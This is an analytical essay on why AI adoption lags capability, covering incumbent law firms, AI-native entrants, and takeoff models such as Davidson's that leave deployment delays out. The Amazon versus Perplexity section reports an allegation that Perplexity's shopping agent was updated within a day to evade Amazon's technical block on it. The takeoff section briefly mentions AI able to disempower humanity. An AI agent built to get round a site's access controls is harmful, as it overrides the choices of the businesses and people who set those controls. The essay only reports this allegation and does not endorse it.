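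For firms that keep the savings from AI, the 20 to 35 years that factory electrification took seem like a high estimate of the delay. Much of that time went into equipment and power supply, and AI users need little of either. The five to seven years that large firms took to get the full benefit of computers are a closer comparison for the redesign, though that figure covers only firms that had already begun.

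### How much of the historical delay came from incumbents' incentives?

For mills that kept their water wheels, reluctance to change probably made up very little of the switching cost. If 90 percent of a switching cost of two months' revenue was sunk investment, the remainder was about six days' revenue, which also had to cover retraining and every other obstacle. Hornbeck and colleagues also estimate that steam lowered the overall value of established mills by bringing in new competitors. Owners therefore had a motive to keep steam out, but they could not stop others from building mills.

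No such figure exists for electrification. Old equipment, the price of power and the cost of new machinery explain a large part of the delay. Stubborn owners can explain only a limited part, because change was fast near hydroelectric plants. But the census would not show whether an owner kept an old factory because it was still cheap to run or because he wanted to avoid competing with his own product.

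The computer studies don't isolate incentives either. Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured when the benefits arrived, and Bresnahan and Greenstein measured how hard it was for users to adapt. A department head who slowed a new system to protect the department's budget would have lengthened both kinds of delay without appearing in the data.

History is least helpful on sellers who charge by the hour and earn less when they work faster, where the case against incumbents is strongest. None of these episodes covers a large group of such sellers. A cotton mill that learned to weave ten hours' worth of cloth in four could sell more cloth, or sell the same amount at a lower cost. The lags in factories and offices therefore suggest how long willing firms need, and a law firm that bills by the hour could take longer if it has too little work to fill the hours it saves.

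## Whether new firms, clients and AI itself can get round incumbents

A law firm that avoids AI can hold up its use only while clients keep sending the firm their work. They have at least four ways round it:

| Route | Example in law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A new firm built around AI | A couple buys an uncontested divorce from a company whose AI prepares the papers | Winning clients, and licences in each state |
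| Clients do the work | A manufacturer's legal department reviews its own contracts | Staff time and expertise |
| Consumers ask a chatbot | A tenant asks what an eviction notice means | The chatbot can't represent the tenant in court |
| An AI developer sells the service | A company that makes AI models sells contract reviews | Liability, licences and the risk of upsetting existing customers |

### Firms built around AI

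Lawhive, a British company founded in 2020, began by selling automation software to small law firms. Kahn (2026), in *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm*, reports that many firms were reluctant to buy it, partly because their lawyers worried that spending less time on a case would make the fee harder to justify. Many of these firms already charged fixed fees and would have kept the savings, so charging fixed fees may not be enough to remove the reluctance. This account comes from Lawhive's chief executive, Pierre Proner, who may be inclined to blame the buyers rather than the software.

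Lawhive then became a law firm itself. It runs two regulated firms in Britain and one in Arizona, where outsiders may own law firms. About 500 lawyers work through its platform on divorces, property sales and other routine matters. Proner told Kahn that AI handles an uncontested divorce application almost by itself, with a lawyer checking the result, and that Lawhive's lawyers earn up to 2.8 times what a traditional practice would pay because they get through more cases. By February 2026 Lawhive's annual revenue exceeded $35 million, up sevenfold in a year.

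Norm Ai, a New York company, is trying something similar with large financial clients. At its affiliated law firm, Norm Law, AI agents do much of the work under the supervision of senior lawyers, and clients pay by outcome, according to The Next Web's *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation to build AI-native law*. To win cautious clients, the law firm relies partly on an incumbent's reputation. Its chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, previously chaired the executive committee of Sidley Austin, one of America's largest law firms.

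Business from Norm's own investors doesn't show that the firm can win other clients, because investors have an extra reason to send it work. Norm Ai (2026) names the investment company Blackstone as the kind of client the firm was built for, and Blackstone is also an investor. LawNext, a legal technology news site, lists Citi, Vanguard and New York Life among the other backers. The Global Legal Post's *A fancy deck and a round of funding* reports that Norm Law had hired 40 lawyers and declined to explain how it would grow beyond its niche.

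Smaller entrants have had mixed fortunes. CodeX TechIndex, Stanford's directory of legal technology companies, lists $86 million in total funding for *Crosby*, a service in which software and lawyers review and negotiate contracts. It lists *General Legal*, an AI-based firm founded in 2025 with $12 million in funding, as no longer active as an independent vendor, so the firm may have closed or joined another company.

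Outside money could give entrants a lasting advantage. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026), a column by the corporate lawyer Eric Dodson Greenberg, argues that law partnerships underinvest because they pay out their profits every year. A partner close to retirement who gives up income to build software may never see the benefit. Greenberg also thinks large firms make much of their profit from routine work that they sell alongside their best partners' advice, and entrants can go after the routine work alone. (Greenberg advises Eudia, which owns one of these new firms.)

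At least one partnership is investing heavily anyway. *The scrambled competitive map*, a June 2026 essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, cites reports that Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-earning law firm, is spending about $500 million of its own revenue over three to four years to build AI. That is nearly twice what Norm has raised in total. Few other firms could afford it, so Greenberg may still be right about most of the profession.

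### Why a successful entrant still needs years

Suppose an entrant has 1 percent of a market and doubles its share every year. It has 32 percent after five years and reaches half after about 5.6. In general, an entrant that starts with *s* percent and doubles every year needs log₂(50/*s*) years. The starting point matters a great deal:

| Starting share | Years to reach half, doubling every year | Years to reach half, tripling every year |
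|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 percent | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 percent | 12.3 | 7.8 |

Lawhive estimates that American consumers and small businesses spend about $200 billion a year on legal services. Even if all of its $35 million came from the United States, it would have less than 0.02 percent of that market. If it doubled every year, it would need about 11.5 years to reach half the market. If it could keep growing sevenfold each year, it would need about four years.

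Sevenfold growth gets harder as a firm gets bigger. Lawhive's revenue averages about $70,000 per lawyer, so many of its lawyers are probably new or part-time. At that average, serving half of the American market would take about 1.4 million lawyers, more than the country has. Lawhive can grow that large only if each lawyer handles far more work, which depends on how much checking the AI's work still needs.

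Customers also get harder to win. The first ones tend to be the keenest, and a large company that reviews its law firms every three years gives an entrant one chance in that time. Growth therefore usually slows as the market fills up. If the ratio of the entrant's share to everyone else's doubles each year, the entrant takes 6.6 years to go from 1 percent of the market to 50 percent, instead of the 5.6 years it would take if its share doubled each year. Reaching 90 percent takes another 3.2 years. A single bad error, a shortage of capital or a state that refuses a licence could cause further delay.

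An entrant can grow faster by buying an established firm. If it has 1 percent of the market and buys a firm with 3 percent, it immediately reaches a share that would take two years to reach by doubling every year. The Harvard essay mentions a software company that bought a regulated law firm while the essay was being revised. Such a purchase brings clients and licences at once, but it also brings partners who are used to billing by the hour and junior lawyers with targets for recorded hours.

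Several entrants can also grow at once. Ten entrants that each start with 1 percent of the market and double their share every year would together reach half in about 2.3 years. Incumbents that adopt AI to keep entrants out also shorten the deployment lag, because the lag ends when AI does most of the work, regardless of which firms run it. The 5.6 years is therefore a poor estimate of the lag for a whole market, though it does show why one impressive new firm can leave most of the market unchanged for years.

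### Clients who keep the work

A company's legal department can move faster than an entrant because it already has the lawyers, the contracts and a client that trusts it. The Harvard essay cites a 2025 survey by Harbor, a legal consultancy, which found that 65 percent of corporate legal departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years. The share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had fallen from 58 to 37 percent, and 85 percent had staff or committees dedicated to AI.

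These answers can be true even though large American law firms' revenue rose 12.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Suppose a company sends all its legal work, worth $100,000, to outside firms. The next year it has $125,000 worth of work and does a tenth of it in-house. The outside firms now get $112,500, or 12.5 percent more, although they have lost a tenth of the work. Higher prices can also hide lost work, and LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes part of the growth to higher rates. It also reports that firms were collecting payment more slowly.

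The survey gives no figures for how much work stayed in-house or how much of it AI did. A department may keep work simply because it has hired more people. Routine, frequent tasks such as supply contracts are the most likely to move in-house, since a company that faces one large lawsuit every ten years has little reason to keep a trial team.

Law firms are preparing for clients to take work away. Ben Allgrove, Baker McKenzie's innovation chief, argues in LawFuel's *Baker McKenzie AI Chief Predicts BigLaw Shakeout* (2026) that firms must share some of AI's savings with clients. If they do, clients will have less reason to move the work, and AI will do more of it inside incumbent firms.

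### Asking a chatbot instead

Consumers can get round a professional without waiting for a new firm or asking permission. Health is the largest known case. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure includes people who wanted a recipe or later saw a doctor, so it doesn't show how many appointments chatbots replaced.

In law, much of this use may not take work from lawyers. Proner estimates that Americans who can't afford a lawyer have a trillion dollars' worth of unmet legal need, five times the existing market. Proner is raising money to serve those people, but the need could be much smaller and still matter. If lawyers handle 100 tenancy disputes in a town and AI helps with another 100 where the tenant would have had no advice, AI is involved in half of the 200 disputes without taking any from the lawyers.

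So AI can spread widely while incumbents keep all their income. It can also spread where nobody checks its output. A tenant who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date may never find out why the case failed, whereas Lawhive's clients have a lawyer who is responsible for the filing.

A chatbot is most useful where advice is all the person needs. It can explain a rash or a lease, but someone with an infection still needs a prescription, and a company that needs a lawyer's formal opinion to close a deal can't substitute a chatbot's answer. Where the law requires a professional's signature, consumers can do more of the preparation themselves but still need the incumbent.

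### AI developers as sellers

AI developers could bypass both law firms and start-ups. They already have the models and millions of users, and they don't have to pay another company for AI. Anthropic's legal add-on, which alarmed investors in legal software in February 2026, was a step in this direction.

But in law, developers have mostly sold tools to lawyers and companies rather than legal advice under their own name. Those tools help in-house departments get round law firms but don't help anyone else do so. One likely reason is liability, since a developer that sold advice would be responsible for it. Another is that law firms are now customers, so a developer that opened its own firm would, like an incumbent, put existing income at risk. Allgrove expects some sellers of legal AI to merge or fail because many offer similar products built on the same models. Developers are better placed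 than those sellers to survive a price war.

In shopping, developers have gone further and built agents that not only recommend products but also buy them on the shop's website. This has led to the clearest fight so far over whether an incumbent can shut agents out.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Incumbents can defend themselves by controlling something newcomers need, such as inside knowledge. Kirkland, for example, is reportedly training 180 technologists on how 250 of its lawyers work, to build AI that the firm will own outright. Incumbents may also control distribution, as Google did by paying to be the default search engine on phones, or access to a platform where customers already have accounts.

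Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it.

Amazon argues that agents should identify themselves and that a business may decide whether to deal with them. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which need the restaurant's agreement. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes Amazon's argument that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations in its store.

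Perplexity replies that the customers choose the tool. It called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*) and argued that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and show people advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Amazon has advertising income to protect. PPC Land puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion and explains that it depends on people browsing. When an AI agent buys a pair of shoes, Amazon still earns money on the sale, but the agent doesn't look at the advertisements. If agents took over a tenth of shopping and advertising revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose almost $7 billion.

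Amazon also runs its own agent, "Buy for Me", which offered more than 500,000 products from other companies' websites, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This looks like a double standard, although The Information reports that Amazon lets retailers opt out, the same choice Amazon wants for itself.

The courts have so far disagreed about whether hacking law applies. In March 2026 a federal judge barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts, but an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Comet sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon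 Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September the court refused to reconsider.

Amazon changed its approach within two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law, which the appeals court had left open. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, because the August ruling depended on technical details of how Comet works. The case is now back before the trial court.

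The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes Amazon's concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon told reporters that Muse seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords, which are kept in secure storage. Perplexity's win had not given other agents a right to access Amazon's site, and Amazon could still block Muse by technical means during the legal dispute.

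Amazon's customers can get round its block on AI agents by shopping elsewhere, and a shop that allows agents has a new way to attract those customers. But many other websites have also blocked agents. The Information reports that most companies have given up on agents that browse shops as a person would.

### Does better AI adopt itself?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI will become easier to adopt as it improves. Before a firm can use early models, someone has to do a lot of tedious work connecting them to its records and redesigning tasks around them. He expected that by about 2027 AI would be more like a "drop-in remote worker" that would read the firm's documents, join its message channels and learn the job as a new employee does. Firms that had waited could then skip the work of adapting to weaker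 models.

Suppose AI saves $300 a contract for the law office that reviews six supply contracts a year, or $1,800 a year, and that setup costs $20,000 in technical work and $3,000 for insurance, security checks and a supervised trial. The office would need almost 13 years to recover the money. If better AI does nearly all the technical work and cuts that part to $500, the office recovers its money in just under two years. A drop like this would make adoption worthwhile for many small buyers who had been right to refuse.

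Some of the evidence since 2024 supports Aschenbrenner, including the jump in ChatGPT Enterprise use among old and new customers in early 2026. Muse could also shop on Amazon without Amazon building anything for it.

Other evidence suggests that AI isn't yet much like a new employee. Lawhive found that existing firms didn't want its software, and got its results by redesigning a law firm from the ground up. Allgrove says complex matters at Baker McKenzie can require three or four AI tools, and someone has to choose between them and combine the results. At Anthropic, where nobody needed persuading to use AI, employees still couldn't read everything their agents wrote.

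The main objection is that the cost of getting permission, covering liability and earning trust doesn't fall just because AI gets better. For the law office, once the technical work costs $500, making it free would shorten the payback time only from 23 months to 20. The remaining $3,000 depends on insurers, clients and regulators. A new employee faces the same barriers, since even a brilliant law graduate needs a licence to appear in court for a client.

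Better AI may even need more permission. An agent that drafts an email needs little access, while one that runs a project needs passwords, a budget and authority to make commitments. The ruling in Perplexity's favour also covered only an agent that worked through the user's own computer. Cooley notes that a more autonomous agent, or one that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers, could still break hacking law. A more capable assistant that shops while the user's laptop is closed might therefore have less legal protection than Comet.

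Trust can grow with capability, but it also takes time. If developers replace the model every few months, an insurer has to decide how much of the old model's claims record applies to the new one.

How quickly better AI is put to use will therefore depend partly on who can give permission. A company that wants AI to review its own contracts can give it access to the files, accept the risk and start the same week. A patient who wants AI to renew a prescription has to wait for the state to allow it, and a shopper who wants an AI agent to use Amazon has to wait for permission from Amazon or a court.

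## What takeoff models assume about deployment, and what a lag changes

The models that forecasters use to estimate the speed of AI takeoff leave out delays in getting permission to use AI, such as a patient waiting for Utah's approval or a shopper waiting for Amazon's. In the best-known model, Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, AI starts work on a task as soon as it can do the task and there are enough chips to run it.

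### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson's model treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers cover at some speed. The distance is the extra effective compute they need to go from training AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do all of them. Each task is weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. The choice of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could already do work worth about $10 trillion a year, which is a fifth of what workers receive if their share is about half of the world's yearly output of $100 trillion.

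Davidson's best guess for the distance is 10,000-fold, though he considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size, or 90,000-fold in total, might cover the distance. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about 100-fold, but they ignore how uneven AI's abilities are. An AI that is far better at some tasks than others could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest.

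The speed depends on how fast algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper and developers raise their spending on the largest training run. At first, people drive all three. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily do about 6 percent of tasks, and that spending then rises faster. With people doing all the research, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer divert many more chips from other uses. Growth averages just over threefold a year, which covers the 10,000-fold distance in eight years.

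Then the model adds AI's own contribution. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks in some kind of work, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), so automating half the tasks at least doubles output. Output can rise further because AI can do far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. Davidson's best guess for the ceiling is 1/(1 − *x*)³, or eightfold when half the tasks are automated. The model applies this reasoning to the whole economy, where higher output pays for more chips, and to AI research, where it produces the research loop.

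| Version of the calculation | Years from 20 percent to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple version, without AI's help | 8 |
| Full model, without AI's help | 12 |
| Full model, with AI's help | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | About 3 |

The median is shorter than the best-guess run for two reasons. Some combinations of inputs imply that AI could already do a noticeable share of the economy's work in 2023, and excluding them shortens the typical distance to about 2,000-fold. Some runs also make AI research easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the runs are below 0.8 years and a tenth are above 12.5. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents an online version of the model in which readers can enter their own inputs.

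Davidson describes the eight-year version as roughly what would happen if developers only ever used AI for demonstrations. So even if nobody used AI for real work, including in AI laboratories, the best-guess takeoff would lengthen from five years to perhaps twelve. Slow adoption by organizations such as law firms and hospitals could cause only part of that delay.

They have a larger effect on the model's figures for economic output. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in an economy but firms let it do only a tenth. People can then concentrate on the remaining nine tenths instead of on half, so the minimum gain in output is 11 percent instead of 100 percent.

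### What "readily" leaves out

AI can "readily" do a task, as Davidson uses the word, if adapting to it would pay and would take a willing organisation no more than a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds that AI does not qualify if people would first have to do a lot of work to restructure the job and prepare suitable inputs. Four imaginary buyers show how this works:

| Buyer | Can AI "readily" do the task? | When AI does the task |
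|---|---|---|
| A company's legal department that needs six months to adapt and starts now | Yes | In six months |
| A hospital that needs three years to replace its records system, however hard it tries | No | In three years or more, unless better AI makes the new system unnecessary |
| A flat-fee law firm that needs six months, but whose partners are busy with other things | Yes | When the partners get round to it |
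| A law firm that bills by the hour and would lose money by adapting | Unclear | When its clients leave or it changes how it charges |

The model therefore counts the hospital's long preparation as a shortcoming of the AI. But the deployment lag begins as soon as AI could do the work at a profit, so the hospital may be two years into its lag before Davidson's model counts AI as able to do it. For the flat-fee firm, the model makes the opposite error, because it counts AI as able to do the task and assumes that AI does it, whatever the partners' priorities.

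The firm that bills by the hour is harder to classify because Davidson's definition does not specify who has to profit. If the firm itself must profit, AI's measured ability would depend on how lawyers bill, which can't be the intention. If any organisation's profit is enough, the task counts as one AI can readily do, because a client's own legal department would gain from using AI for it. On this more sensible reading, the model treats the firm as if it had already stopped refusing to use AI.

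Refusals like this can last well beyond a year. Most football makers in Sialkot refused to use the new cutting die for that long, although they could "readily" have used it from the day they received it.

The one-year condition also makes takeoff look faster. The tasks in a job depend on one another, so a firm may have to reorganise for years before weak AI can do a fifth of them. Suppose the AI of year 0 could do 20 percent of tasks after five years of reorganisation, while the better AI of year 2 could do them after a few months. If AI can readily do every task by year 4, the model counts takeoff from year 2 instead of year 0, so it lasts two years instead of four. Davidson uses this shorter takeoff to account partly for deployment delays.

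A reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that a shorter distance is not always a good substitute for a delay. The objection matters most if AI progress feeds on itself and accelerates. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3. Ten doublings then take just under 24 months. If researchers need an extra three months to put each improved version to work, ten doublings take about 54 months, and the pace can never exceed one doubling every three months. A shorter distance reduces the number of doublings but doesn't limit their speed. The reviewer thought the delays might well shrink towards zero as AI improves, and wanted Davidson either to argue for that assumption or to include the delays in the model.

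### How Davidson adjusted for the missing lag

Davidson lists the missing deployment lag among the model's limitations and expects the omission to distort the results in two ways. If people are slow to put early AI to work, it starts helping with research later, so full automation arrives later and takeoff is slower. But if weaker AI takes longer to deploy than stronger AI, the early milestones are delayed more than the late ones, and the time between them shrinks. Davidson thinks the first effect matters more for capability takeoff, and so expects that takeoff to be somewhat slower than the model predicts.

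Davidson chose the size of the adjustment by judgement. He lengthened his takeoff estimate by about 30 percent in general, and added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff takes less than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

| Percentile | Model's result, in years | Davidson's own estimate, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
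| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The median barely moves because the two adjustments pull in opposite directions.

The 30 percent adjustment covers delays in using AI for AI research, the time displaced workers need to move to other tasks, and work the model omits, such as gathering training data. For a three-year takeoff, it comes to about 11 months in total. It is not an estimate of how much incumbents slow deployment. Davidson expected only short delays in using AI for AI research, and a law firm that keeps AI away from its contracts doesn't cause those delays. The adjustment also excludes any deliberate delay of more than six months by developers or governments who fear a catastrophe.

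Davidson instead accounts for incumbents in a separate guess that impact takeoff would take around ten years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* also discusses who else might hold back deployment. A developer may keep its best AI for its own research if it expects that doing so will improve its next model faster. Even eager buyers would then have to wait, and use could rise abruptly once the developer decided to sell. Regulators could also relax restrictions quickly if a very capable AI made an honest and persuasive case to them that it could cure diseases.

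Davidson's post gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. That amount corresponds to about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Davidson called the estimate especially shaky. A very fast capability takeoff could also keep AI's economic contribution that low, even if buyers were not reluctant.

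### Kannegieter's review and the replies

Trent Kannegieter gives five arguments for longer timelines. Only one concerns deployment, a three-part argument that automation may add less to output than Davidson assumed.

Kannegieter pointed out that a firm can profit from AI that does worse work than a person. If a trader costs a bank $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000, replacing the trader with a program that costs almost nothing and brings in $140,000 would leave the bank almost $90,000 a year better off. Davidson's model assumes that AI at least matches the output of the people it replaces. Kannegieter added that firms can't accept a worse substitute where mistakes are dangerous, so going from 20 to 100 percent could take much longer than the early progress suggests.

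Automated work also becomes cheap, and so makes up a smaller share of the economy. And people who lose their jobs to machines may not find equally productive work. Kannegieter cited AT&T's telephone operators as an example. If automating half of all tasks multiplied output by 1.5 instead of 2, there would be less money for AI research and chips.

Davidson replied that the model's assumptions about output were indeed unrealistic, but that the share of output going to AI matters more than the total. The arithmetic supports this while that share is rising quickly. If it rises tenfold, spending on AI grows 20-fold when output doubles and 15-fold when output rises by half. With spending tripling every year, developers would make up the difference in about three months. But once the share stops rising and spending doubles only every three years, the same shortfall would take them about 15 months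 to make up.

Davidson's one important exception was that delays in deployment could postpone the whole surge in spending if investors have to see profits before they "wake up". Kannegieter accepted that a larger share could make up for lower output.

Davidson has acknowledged that displaced workers in the model move instantly to tasks AI can't yet do. Davidson thinks this assumption matters more in an industry such as trucking, where AI might take over an entire job, than in AI research, where it is more likely to take over parts of one.

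Incumbents' incentives got only brief attention. The review warned that AI would attract more lobbying, and cited the American Medical Association as a group that can protect its interests against the public's wishes. A commenter on the review argued that companies would lobby against technology that made their recent investments obsolete, and that the workers it displaced would join them, forming a stronger bloc than either group alone. South Carolina's optometrists fit this description because many both own their practice and do the work. But employers and workers can also oppose each other, as they did over automation at American ports.

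Neither Kannegieter nor Davidson estimated how long such resistance might last. When they discussed deployment, they mainly debated how much money it would bring in, and they took for granted that firms would use AI wherever it was profitable.

### A small model of delay

A few lines of arithmetic can show what a lag does to the speed of takeoff. Let *c*(*y*) be the year in which AI becomes able to do a share *y* of all tasks, and let *L*(*y*) be the lag for AI of that strength, meaning the number of years before people put it to work. The year in which AI is actually doing a share *x* of tasks is then

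*D*(*x*) = the smallest value of *c*(*y*) + *L*(*y*) over all *y* ≥ *x*.

The formula includes every *y* from *x* upwards because AI that can do more tasks can also do the easier ones. A firm that never adopted last year's AI may start with this year's.

Suppose AI can do 20 percent of tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 3, so capability takeoff lasts three years. Suppose too that *c* and *L* change steadily in between.

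| Lag for AI that can do 20 percent | Lag for AI that can do everything | AI does 20 percent of tasks | AI does all tasks | Impact takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| 8 years | 1 year | Year 4 | Year 4 | 0 years |
| 2 years | 10 years | Year 2 | Year 13 | 11 years |

With a constant five-year lag, everything happens later but at the same speed. A worker whose job is at risk gets five more years to prepare, and then AI takes over as quickly as it would have without the lag.

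When the lag falls from eight years to one, the weaker AI never comes into use. On its own it would have done so in year 8, but AI that can do everything arrives in year 3, and by year 4 people are using it for the easy tasks as well as the hard ones. A law firm in this economy would go from almost no AI to AI that can do all of its lawyers' cognitive work, without years of half-automated contract review in between.

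When the lag rises from two years to ten, AI takes over the early tasks quickly and the last ones slowly. This could happen if buyers can use early AI on their own authority, but handing over the remaining tasks requires new laws or managers giving up their own jobs. Stronger AI may also need more permission than weaker AI.

The three results follow a simple rule. Impact takeoff lasts as long as capability takeoff, plus the last lag minus the first, and if that sum is negative, impact takeoff takes no time at all. The average length of the lag affects only when AI's impact arrives. Davidson's guesses of three years for capability and around ten for impact therefore imply that the last tasks wait about seven years longer than the first. (Davidson's ten years run only to 95 percent of tasks, so this is approximate.)

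Whether the predicted ten-year delay among lawyers would slow takeoff depends on how long other occupations take to adopt AI. If every occupation takes ten years, takeoff starts late but runs at full speed. If shops and warehouses take two years and lawyers take ten, AI's impact is spread over a longer period.

The evidence on incumbents gives some support to both a falling and a rising lag. Better AI can do more of its own setup, and a firm can't ignore AI for long once it saves rivals more than their entire profit margin. Both effects shorten the lag as AI improves. But better software doesn't by itself make licences and liability easier to deal with, and they probably apply to a larger share of the tasks that AI takes over last, which could lengthen the lag.

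A mixture of the two gives a jump followed by a delay. Suppose AI that can do 20 percent of tasks would take eight years to deploy because it is hard to set up. AI that can do 60 percent arrives after a year and a half and takes only two years to deploy, because anyone can start using it. AI that can do every task arrives in year 3 but takes six years to deploy because the law has to change. AI then takes over the first 60 percent of tasks all at once in the middle of year 3, and the rest in year 9.

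An incumbent that refuses to adopt AI affects *L* only until others bypass it. If a profession would hold out for ten years but new firms would take over most of its market in six, the lag is six years. If better AI lets those firms take over in three, the lag falls to three even though the profession is just as unwilling, so a falling lag doesn't show that incumbents have changed their minds.

This model has two large gaps. It treats *L* as a property of the AI, though in practice the lag also depends on the task and on who controls that task. It also keeps the dates in *c* fixed, so in the model slow deployment never delays AI research.

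### How newer models treat adoption

Epoch AI, which wrote the code for Davidson's model, has since built its own, *GATE* (2025). It keeps the link between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do. If AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start and full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points to the share.

*GATE* differs from Davidson's model mainly in how it sets investment. Davidson assumed growth rates for spending before and after investors recognize AI's economic potential. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides the economy's income among consumption, chips, research and other equipment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner uses AI for a task when the benefits exceed the costs.

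Some things slow the planner down. Chips and other equipment cost disproportionately more when built quickly. Users can choose whether displaced workers all move at once to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good. Users can also make the planner uncertain about how much compute automation will require, which tends to delay investment.

These are adjustment costs, which would slow even an economy in which everyone wanted AI. Refusal is different because it depends on who gains and who loses. When AI cuts a document review from 40 hours to 8, the law firm loses the fees that the client saves. For the planner, the loss and the saving cancel out, and 32 hours of a lawyer's time are freed for other work. The planner would therefore always adopt AI in this case, but the partner who controls the review might not.

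*GATE* accepts any curve linking compute to automation, so a user could try to imitate refusal by lowering the curve to keep AI out of, say, a fifth of all tasks. But the model would then not distinguish between AI that lawyers refuse to use and AI that can't do legal work. It also automates tasks strictly in order of difficulty. Incentives can change when a task is automated but not the order, so an easy task protected by a powerful profession can't be automated later than a hard task that nobody protects.

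Epoch AI acknowledges much of this, listing market structure and strategic behaviour among the model's omissions, although it has AI developers in mind rather than their customers. It also suggests that later versions could include rules against automating occupations such as lawyers and judges. Such rules would capture the effect of licensing requirements, but not a law partner's reluctance to give up billable hours.

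Other recent work leaves out the wider economy. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario AI 2027, released a model that concentrates on AI research. It covers AI taking over coding and then deciding which experiments are worth running, and it takes the growth of computing power as given. Davidson moved in the same direction, studying with co-authors at the research organisation Forethought how much AI progress would speed up once AI could do all AI research, even without more chips.

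| Model | Who decides whether AI does a task | What can delay its use | Can it represent an incumbent's refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Nobody; AI does whatever it readily can | A shortage of chips to run it | No |
| *GATE* | One planner for the whole economy | The cost of building chips and equipment quickly | Only by treating AI as less able than it is |
| AI Futures Project's model | In effect, AI developers | Bottlenecks in AI research | No; other industries are outside the model |
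| Davidson's work at Forethought | In effect, AI developers | Bottlenecks in AI research | No; other industries are outside the model |
| The small model of delay | Nobody; the user enters a lag | Anything | Yes, but only as a number of years |

A model of AI research can reasonably leave out law firms, because the people who decide whether to use AI in research are mostly the people who gain from it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* predicts that AI's impact within AI research will follow its abilities fairly closely, for much the same reason. Leaving out law firms does harm when someone plans for the legal profession to change in the year given by one of these models.

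To explain refusal rather than assume it, a model would need at least an incumbent with income to lose, a newcomer with none to lose, and clients who can switch between them. The example of the lease monopolist and the newcomer includes the first two for a single market. Extending it to a whole economy would require estimating how fast clients switch in each industry. In law, the best evidence so far comes from a few young firms such as Lawhive.

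## Whether slow adoption slows AI research and the growth of computing power

When a law firm refuses to use AI, AI laboratories sell less software and have less money for chips. They also get fewer records of AI doing legal work, which they might have learned from. But the firm's refusal does not stop a laboratory from using AI for its own research. AI progress could therefore depend on wide deployment for money or data, but not for the use of AI in research.

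### AI research needs no outside customer

A laboratory that uses AI to write code is its own customer. It doesn't bill anyone for the time, so finishing a ten-hour job in four hours lets it start the next experiment sooner. Its researchers don't need a licence to use AI. They may worry about their jobs, and at Anthropic they already struggle to read everything their agents write, but neither problem gets worse when law firms or hospitals are slow to adopt AI.

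Davidson's best guess is that takeoff would last about 12 years without AI's help and about 5 with it. The seven-year difference is a rough upper limit on how much slow adoption could lengthen takeoff. It includes the effect of AI's help with algorithms and chip design as well as with the rest of the economy, where most incumbents are.

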